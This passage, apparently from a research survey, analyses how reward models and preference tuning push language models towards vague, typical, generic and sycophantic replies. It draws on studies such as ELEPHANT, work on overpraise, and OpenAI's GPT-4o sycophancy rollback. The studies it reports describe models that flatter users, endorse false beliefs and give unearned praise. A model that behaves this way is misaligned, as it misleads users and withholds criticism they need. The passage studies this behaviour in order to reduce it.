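If raters dislike hedging, they may still accept vagueness. A rater who dislikes doubt would mark down "Smaller classes might explain part of the rise in your school's grades, though I can't tell how much", even though the comment is specific. One who looks only for factual errors might find nothing wrong with "This is a thoughtful, well-argued essay with a clear structure", which is confident but vague. Together, these two tendencies would favour confident generalities.

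Lambert's list of the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models includes hedging as well as stock phrases, which is hard to reconcile with a simple bias against hedging. One possible explanation is that raters like stock warnings to consult a professional but dislike admissions that the assistant doesn't know the answer. Testing this would require pairs of responses that vary hedging and vagueness separately.

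### Rewards that depend on the response alone

A reward model could also favour generic text because its score depends more on the response alone than on how well the response fits the prompt.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM* how ordinary training can make g too important. Both responses in a pair normally address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt. For example, if the winning response is longer in 80% of pairs, the model can reach 80% accuracy by choosing the longer response. More pairs of the same kind won't necessarily correct this, because length and quality may rise together throughout the data.

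Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took pairs of responses that a reward model had seen in training and replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The reward gap within each pair stayed centred on its original value, even though a new prompt can change which response is better.

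They estimate the prompt-free part by averaging over prompts. Suppose Δ(x) is the first response's lead over the second when both are scored with prompt x. The prompt-free lead is the number d for which

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Once d is subtracted, the reward model has no preference between the two responses on average. Suppose the praise-and-advice reply trails the critical reply by 0.2 on the student's essay and leads it by 2.2 on another essay, and both essays get equal weight. Then d is 1. On the student's own essay, the prompt-related part favours the criticism by 1.2, but the prompt-free part offsets most of this. Subtracting d resembles the MMI method of subtracting a reply's general log-probability, log p(T).

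The method is least informative for very specific responses. Mao and colleagues average over prompts, weighting each by how likely it is given the two responses. If only one essay could have prompted the comment about class sizes, the average covers only that essay, and the reward model's whole preference counts as prompt-free even if it depends on the essay's details. The researchers also acknowledge that a real reward may not be a simple sum of two parts.

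To show the effect on training, the researchers took a set of preference pairs and added altered copies of half of them. In each copy, they added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preferred response to match. A reward model that took account of the instruction could have learned from both versions. But the model trained on this data mostly learned the length preference in the altered copies, and its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response, fell from 52.0% to 46.4%.

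Other results show that reward models do respond to the prompt. *Poolwise* scored responses with their own prompts and with unrelated ones. Across five widely used reward models, an unrelated prompt lowered the score by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four random ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. When *Poolwise* replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help", the original prompt scored highest only about as often as chance, as one would expect for a reply that fits any prompt.

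These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues. If a wrong prompt lowers the scores of both responses in a pair by 3, the difference between the scores doesn't change. A reward model can therefore easily detect an irrelevant answer, yet choose between two relevant ones by their length or layout. How it chooses between relevant answers matters more for generic feedback, because a comment like "well-argued" is on topic for every essay.

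Preference labels may do little to teach reward models to favour specificity. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from the response, much as the reverse model in MMI predicts a message from its reply. They applied it to 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The network reconstructed the prompt better from the preferred response than from the rejected one only about half the time, so responses more closely connected to the prompt were neither more nor less likely to be preferred. But both responses in a pair usually share a subject, and an embedding of the whole prompt might miss differences in how they treat its details.

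A high prompt-free score favours responses that suit every prompt, because specific comments may not fit. Suppose a reward model gives a specific comment 2 points if it fits the essay and −2 if it doesn't. A comment that fits with probability p scores 4p − 2 points on average. If a stock comment scores 0, specific comments score higher on average once more than half of them fit. If the reward model adds a point for the stock comment's pleasant tone and tidy form, at least three quarters of the specific comments have to fit to score as well.

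The stock comment also earns a point on every essay, so training keeps reinforcing it, while the comment about class sizes is useful to only one student. An assistant could still learn to look for rival explanations in general, but that is harder than learning a phrase.

### Changing the training pairs

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the reward a response earns regardless of the prompt by adding training pairs with responses borrowed from other prompts. The new pairs rank any response written for the prompt above a borrowed one and treat two borrowed responses as a tie, so a phrase or layout that was common among winners now appears among losers too. This raised a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the researchers used the model's scores to pick the best of 64 responses, the average length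 of the chosen response fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the winning responses in the training data. A reward model trained in the usual way tended to select responses with the phrase, while the one trained with borrowed responses did so less often.

These rules should also work against generic replies. If the researchers take a comment that would fit any essay and pair it with an essay it wasn't written for, it counts as borrowed and loses to the response written for that essay, even if it fits equally well. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how generic the responses were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

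Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted their five features directly. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither response had it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to prefer the chosen response over the altered one. They used 1,000 such pairs for vagueness. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

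| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair worked best on vagueness, and average scores on RewardBench barely changed. On structure and sycophancy, the reward models matched people's choices less closely after the repair. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had previously favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less. But the confidence intervals for both changes include zero, so these side effects may be due to chance.

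When the researchers trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose vague answers less often, falling from about 61% to 38.5% of the time, and their miscalibration on vagueness fell by 17.9 points. One set of pairs can therefore reduce several faults at once, though in this test it reduced vagueness slightly less than training on vagueness alone.

Part of the improvement on vagueness may be specific to the test. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, following the same instructions, so the reward models could have learned to detect its particular way of being vague. The researchers also didn't train an assistant on the repaired reward models' scores.

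That last step matters because, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, removing one bias from a reward model may lead training to push the assistant towards another, as the length penalty did with confidence. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone without another taking its place. Showing this would require training an assistant with the repaired reward, or at least using that reward to select its responses, and then measuring other features of what it writes. For vagueness, one such feature would be invented detail, because a reward model that has learned to reject generalities might reward precise claims whether or not they are true.

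## How training enlarges a slight taste for familiar text

When β is small, the optimum turns a modest gap in reward into a large gap in probability, as in the essay example. A reward model's slight preference for vague or familiar text can therefore become a strong preference in the assistant. Researchers have worked out this effect for several kinds of preference, and the best-known case is a preference for familiar text.

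### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate responses give extra credit to text that is easy to predict. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call this tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

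r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The first term is the response's actual usefulness. The second is the log-probability a base model assigns to the response, which is a proxy for familiarity, and α is the weight raters put on it. If α is 0, raters reward only usefulness.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then calculated each response's average log-probability per token, ℓ, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula:

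P(first response rated more helpful) = σ(α · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At those values, a response one standard deviation more typical than the response it is paired with gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

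Two equally correct responses can still differ in other ways. A rambling or garbled response is harder to predict and less helpful, so part of α could be a justified dislike of bad writing. The researchers' check on four more datasets controls for even less, because most of them have no separate correctness ratings. Across the four datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so not all of these preferences were human.

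AI judges don't always prefer familiar text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had small models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two short stories, and adjusted the results for length. For each extra unit of average log-probability per token, an OLMo-2 judge was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose a story. By comparison, an α of 0.57 implies about 14 points when the choice is otherwise even. The Zephyr judges slightly favoured the less predictable story. For all but one of the seven judges, the data were consistent with no preference either way. Post-training did little to increase any judge's preference for predictable stories. These were small models judging fiction, so the result may not hold for the large models that label preference data.

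### How the taste becomes an exponent

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum produces the factor exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains π_ref once, so the two combine:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and a weaker KL penalty makes γ larger.

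Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so rescaling gives the jokes new probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The chance that two people who ask for a joke hear the same one rises from 30% to 49%. The jokes stay in the same order of likelihood, as they would if a user lowered the sampling temperature. As γ grows, the probability of the most common joke approaches 1.

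Typicality acts mainly as a tie-breaker. With γ at 3, the rarest joke would catch up with the most common one if its true reward were about 0.42 higher, an advantage that would win only 60% of comparisons on its own. A clearly better response can therefore overcome the bias, so Zhang and colleagues expect collapse where many answers are about equally good, as in creative writing.

The measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. With a β of 0.1, that gives a γ of about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if α isn't converted.

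The effect can still be large, because long responses differ widely in total log-probability. A response one standard deviation more typical than another earns about 0.35 more reward. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of choosing the more typical response over the other by e^3.5, or about 33. The estimates therefore support strong sharpening at that β, but a γ of 6.7 would greatly exaggerate it.

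### When a majority becomes nearly everyone

The same arithmetic applies to any taste that most labelers share. Slocum and colleagues derive the general rule for two responses. If a proportion p of labelers prefer the first, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and at the optimum

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a 60% preference for one of them means odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so it gives the favoured response about 98% of the time. The table shows this percentage for other cases.

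| Labelers who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

A favoured response can end up less common after training if the reference model rarely gave it. For example, a 60% preference at β = 0.1 would raise a response from 5% of the time to about 75%.

Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Labellers may barely care which one a response uses, but a model trained to the optimum will use the slightly more popular one nearly every time. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether such a preference could explain chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". They imitated the labelling process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. These words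 are uncommon in ordinary writing, so a taste for familiar text is unlikely to explain the preference. Optimisation can evidently enlarge a taste for unusual text as well. Juzek and Ward add that labellers and users may expect different vocabulary.

Some of this enlargement is useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If careless labelers pick the better of two responses only 60% of the time, developers still want the assistant to give the better one every time. The Bradley–Terry model treats that case the same as one in which 60% of people sincerely prefer one response and 40% the other.

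The reward models' 61% skew towards vague answers can't go into this formula, which needs the size of the reward gap.

### Blaming the objective or the path

Researchers often attribute mode collapse to flawed optimisation, such as too little exploration. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a perfect optimiser would often collapse too, because the best solution to the problem developers set is itself concentrated. They take the logarithm of the odds between two responses at the optimum:

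log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The researchers consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the odds favoring the higher-reward response are e^100 to 1, a 44-digit number.

When two responses earn equal rewards, the last term is zero, so they keep the odds they had under the reference model whatever the value of β. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, which the reference model gives 30% and 2% of the time, and its other answers are wrong. Correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model almost never gives a wrong answer. It gives the common solution about 94% of the time and the rare one about 6%. The output is now concentrated on the common solution, even though the odds between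 the two are still 15 to 1, and weakening the penalty further wouldn't change those odds.

This is consistent with typicality bias, a preference among raters for familiar text. With this bias, the more familiar of two equally useful responses gets a higher reward, so training increases its odds over the other. Without it, the rewards are equal and γ is 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the model collapsed further than their formula requires. They rewarded a small Qwen model equally for answering "1" or "2". At the optimum, the model would have kept its original odds between the two. But in all but one of the ordinary training runs, it ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which it had favoured from the start.

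Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces, so it gets more practice at the common ones. For a simplified model that picks among a fixed set of outcomes, with no KL penalty, they show that

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

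Here pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. In the mathematics example, the average reward starts at 0.32, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.68. The upward push is 0.30 × 0.68, or 0.204, on the common solution and 0.02 × 0.68, or about 0.014, on the rare one. The common solution therefore pulls ahead, although both are equally good. If all the wrong answers count as one outcome, the odds of the common solution over the rare one rise under this equation from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%.

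Sinha and colleagues' equation allows exceptions to the collapse they call inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer.

A KL penalty opposes the drift, and in the simplified model it would restore the 15-to-1 odds if training ran to completion. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this expected endpoint. Sinha and colleagues describe how training can deviate before reaching it, especially when the penalty is weak or absent. Their account doesn't apply directly to DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses.

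The evidence from the Olmo 3 models is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues report that variety rose slightly during the Think line's final stage of reinforcement learning, even though the developers used no KL penalty. In the Instruct line, the same kind of training reduced variety on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. They attribute that loss to a reward that concentrated probability on the dominant correct strategy. The Think model had little variety left to lose, so its small gain is weak evidence against either theory.

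### A rule for any property of a response

Shapira and colleagues give a more general result, which predicts whether tuning will make any measurable property of responses more common. Let g be a bounded number that describes a response, such as 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. If w = exp(r/β) is the weight that the optimum gives a response, the average of g after tuning is E_ref[g·w]/E_ref[w], where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. Subtracting the original average gives

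E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w]

Since the denominator is always positive, a property becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the exponential of the reward is positive, which means that responses with more of the property tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues treat the base model as the reference.

The paper applies the identity to agreement with false beliefs, but the identity holds for any bounded property. Applying it to genericness is an inference that the paper did not test. Suppose half of a base model's comments on the student's essay are generic, and every generic comment earns 0.5 more reward than every specific one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers would prefer the generic comment about 62% of the time. At β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a generic comment by e², or about 7.4, which raises the generic share from 50% to 7.4/8.4,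 or about 88%.

The final share of generic comments also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of the base model's comments were generic, the same reward gap would raise that to about 7%.

The example also assumes that all specific comments score alike, which is unlikely. Suppose generic comments always score 0.5, while half of the specific ones score 1 because they identify a real flaw and half score −1 because they misread the essay. Generic comments then score 0.5 more on average. With a strong penalty (β = 2), their share rises from 50% to 53%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), it falls to 21%, because the exponential weights the highest-scoring comments so heavily. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy. They say that the average gap determines the direction only under weak optimisation, and that a few very high scores can reverse it under strong optimisation.

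An ideal optimiser would therefore make feedback more specific, provided the reward model gave its highest scores to comments that found real flaws. The critics' argument is stronger for actual training. If an assistant can't reliably tell a real flaw from a misreading, the average score of its specific comments matters more than the highest score, and a stock comment is safer.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on agreement. They divided questions by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to responses that endorsed the user's mistake or to those that corrected it. They then sampled several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more samples, the selected response agreed with the user more often on questions where average scores favoured agreement, and less often where they favoured correction. Picking the best sample isn't training,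 but it applies similar pressure. Researchers could repeat the test for genericness by first sorting comments into generic and specific.

### Typical replies and generic replies

Typicality bias, whose strength α measures, is a preference for likely text, so it doesn't lead directly to generic replies. Like log p(T|S) in the MMI score, log π_ref(y|x) measures how likely a response is given its own prompt, but whether the response is generic also depends on how likely it is given other prompts.

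A typical answer to a detailed prompt can be specific. If a reply quotes the student's sentence about grades, a base model can easily predict the quoted words because they are already in the prompt. When a question has one well-known answer, the typical reply would fit few other questions.

The bias favours generic replies when there are many specific ones to choose from. In the earlier example, people answer "What are you doing?" with "I don't know" 2% of the time, and with each of 196 specific answers 0.5% of the time. If all the replies are equally useful and differ only in typicality, sharpening with a γ of 3 raises "I don't know" from 2% of the output to about 25%, and a γ of 5 raises it to 84%. The specific answers lose out because each one is rare, even though together they began with 98% of the probability.

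Feedback on an essay may resemble this case, since an assistant could make hundreds of different specific comments but has only a few ways to say that the essay is clear and well argued. However, it is harder to assume here that all the responses are equally useful. A comment about the class sizes is much more useful to the student than praise, and if the reward model scored it higher for that reason, the difference could outweigh the bias.

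### How far trained models follow the theory

These results describe ideal optima or simplified training. Shapira and colleagues note that limited data and approximate optimisation could change the predicted effect.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model against a learned reward model and found a much milder collapse than one might expect from the exponential formulas. On creative requests, the model averaged 4.01 meaningfully different answers before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Both drops are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. Earlier post-training may already have removed much of the model's variety.

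If typicality bias strongly shaped preference tuning, text should also become more predictable at that stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured this with 1,389 short stories written by OLMo-2 and Zephyr models at each stage of training. They scored each family's stories with the other family's base model, using surprisal, the average negative log-probability per token. The table shows the change relative to stories written by each family's own base model.

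| Family | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

Stories became more predictable to this outside reader during supervised fine-tuning and slightly less predictable during DPO. But to each family's own final model, relative to its base model, the DPO stories were more familiar than the earlier ones. DPO seems to have strengthened a house style without making the stories easier for the outside reader to predict. The theory concerns probability under the reference model, which for DPO is normally the fine-tuned model, and neither comparison measures that directly. The results therefore don't refute the theory, but they give little support to the idea that DPO pulls fiction towards generally typical text. They also fit the earlier evidence that much of the loss of variety comes before preference tuning.

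Sometimes a reward turns into an obvious habit. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the word to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

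Mentioning goblins is neither typical nor generic, but the case shows an effect that the formulas leave out. As goblins became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality, even though the reward never scored those responses. The optimum treats each prompt separately, but training a real model on one kind of prompt can change its responses to another. Rewarding a stock comment on essays could therefore make it more common in feedback on poems and business plans.

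Model-written responses containing the creatures also ended up among the supervised fine-tuning examples, so later models could learn the habit by imitation. The fine-tuning examples for the Olmo 3 models came largely from other companies' assistants, including GPT-4, which had themselves been preference-tuned. Some of the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from preference judgements made while training an earlier model, and comparing the stages of a single model can't show how much.

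## Agreement with the user, and how it relates to genericness

Stock comments often agree with the user, but some ways of agreeing require a much closer reading of the user's material than others.

### Four ways to side with the user

In the essay example, an assistant could agree with a false claim by telling the student that the rise in grades does prove her point. It could praise the essay beyond its merit by calling it well argued. If she asked how to make her proof more persuasive, it could accept her framing and give tips on persuasive writing without asking whether she has a proof. If she said she was nervous about handing in the essay, it could affirm her feelings by telling her that nerves are understandable. Reassurance becomes sycophantic if it replaces criticism she needs.

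Praise and reassurance require the least reading. "Well-argued" fits any essay, and "that's understandable" fits any worry. An assistant has to find a false claim to agree with it, although a bare "you're right" fits any assertion. To accept a user's framing, the assistant has to read enough to answer the request, but not enough to notice what is wrong with the framing. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a longboarder who wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, which would suit almost anyone who wants to be braver. A person replied that the fear was healthy, which makes sense only in light of the accidents.

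Cheng and colleagues built ELEPHANT, a test of whether models protect a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice, then had GPT-4o label both the models' answers and human answers.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language (hedges and suggestions instead of plain advice) | 87% | 20% |
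| Indirect action (advice to cope or reflect, not to change the situation) | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

These models are now old, and people aren't a perfect standard for comparison, since strangers online may be blunter than a good adviser. But some of the models' wording was clearly stock. "Might help" appeared in 37% of GPT-4o's answers and "take time" in 21%.

A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and not another. Gemini 1.5 Flash protected users' face the least of the eight models, but it ranked as the most sycophantic in an earlier test of whether models give in to factual challenges. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides what people perceive as sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters tended to see more empathy in responses they found uncritically agreeable, so they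 may have trouble telling kindness from agreement.

### From labelers' choices to the reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy comes from a 2023 study of preference data by Sharma and colleagues. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Cheng and colleagues found a narrower preference in responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but did not differ in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. An assistant can provide both emotional validation and indirect language with stock phrases.

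Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a taste gives agreement a higher reward. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, and mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If p is the proportion of labelers who prefer the agreeing response in a pair, their bias statistic is

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log(p/(1 − p))

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labelers correctly, B(x) equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. The kind of response with the higher average reward can still lose a simple vote. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the agreeing response in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreeing responses get 54% of the votes, yet B(x) is about −0.09, so correcting responses have the higher average reward.

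Labelers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who writes a mistaken prompt usually believes the mistake. They predict that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent labelers, but did not test this.

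Researchers measured how often rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the assistant's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128.

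The average score favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The proportion was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The instructions also changed the style of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the measured preference may be for an encouraging tone. Agreement is also not always an error, since one prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

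As the previous section described, this tilt predicted whether picking the highest-scoring of several responses would make agreement more or less common. Picking the best of N multiplies each response's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. With N at 16, a response that outscores 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The researchers measured the tilt on one model's responses and selected among another's, so the prediction did not depend on one model's quirks. The second model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

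### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward when a response endorses a false belief:

r_corrected(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ · A(x,y)

Here A is 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest λ that stops tuning from making agreement more common is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its other responses. If every agreeing response earns 0.5 more than every other response, λ is 0.5 and cancels the advantage. Of all the assistants that agree no more often than the reference model, this correction gives the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers proved this mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty.

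The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, and Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement. It also treats corrections and non-committal answers alike, because neither endorses the user's belief. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake half the time, corrects it a quarter of the time, and gives a non-committal answer the rest of the time. The rewards are 1 for endorsements, 0.5 for non-committal answers and 0 for corrections. At β = 0.25, the penalty keeps endorsements at 50%, but tuning still raises non-committal answers from 25% to 44% and cuts corrections from 25% to 6%.

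### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on ratings from people who had written the prompts themselves, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect. The update cannot test their conjecture because OpenAI combined the new reward with changes to the use of memory and recent data, and its account includes no comparison without the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had also seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

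In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and they did not yet incorporate its research on related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers who felt that something was off did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The trial with a small number of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model would score better on those measures.

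The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, then began fully withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat faults in behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### When agreement appears in training

The GPT-4o episode and the theory of labeler bias both suggest that preference tuning is a cause of sycophancy, but sycophancy can also arise earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of small models at each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, with 50% as neutral. The social score averages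 several ELEPHANT measures. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
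| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in every family. The base models already tended to accept the user's framing. Olmo 3's score on opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in its final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference tuning.

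Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. Preferred responses produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three model families, which fits the earlier finding that preference data favour agreement. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference tuning, and the datasets that produced the pattern most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning.

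These results make preference tuning an unlikely main cause of sycophancy in these models. Human preferences could still have contributed, because preference-tuned models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. The results also weaken the guarantee behind the agreement penalty, because an assistant that gives in to users no more often than its base model could still give in very often. However, the base models' high scores may partly reflect malformed answers.

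### Praise that hardly depends on the work

Unearned praise persists in more recent models. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) compared the praise in a response with the amount warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. "Great job" may be fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but an engineer shouldn't need it. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

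Most of the overpraise occurred on questions without an answer key. Claude overpraised 41.9% of answers to moral questions and 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's overpraise rate from 7.1% to 15.2%.

GPT-5.4's praise also depended only weakly on how much the work deserved. Between the tenth of cases that deserved the least praise and the tenth that deserved the most, the warranted amount rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the actual amount rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The top of the scale is a harsh standard, because a sentence of the strongest praise counts as 1 and a response would need at least nine of them to reach 8.12. The results at the bottom are stronger evidence, because work that deserved almost no praise still received some.

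Some of this flattery was generic, but some depended on the user's exact words. Claude called a therapist's shallow moral argument "thoughtful and well-reasoned", which resembles the stock reply to the student. In another test, a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude said it found the tension between "jumble" and "balance" genuinely interesting.

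### One drift or two?

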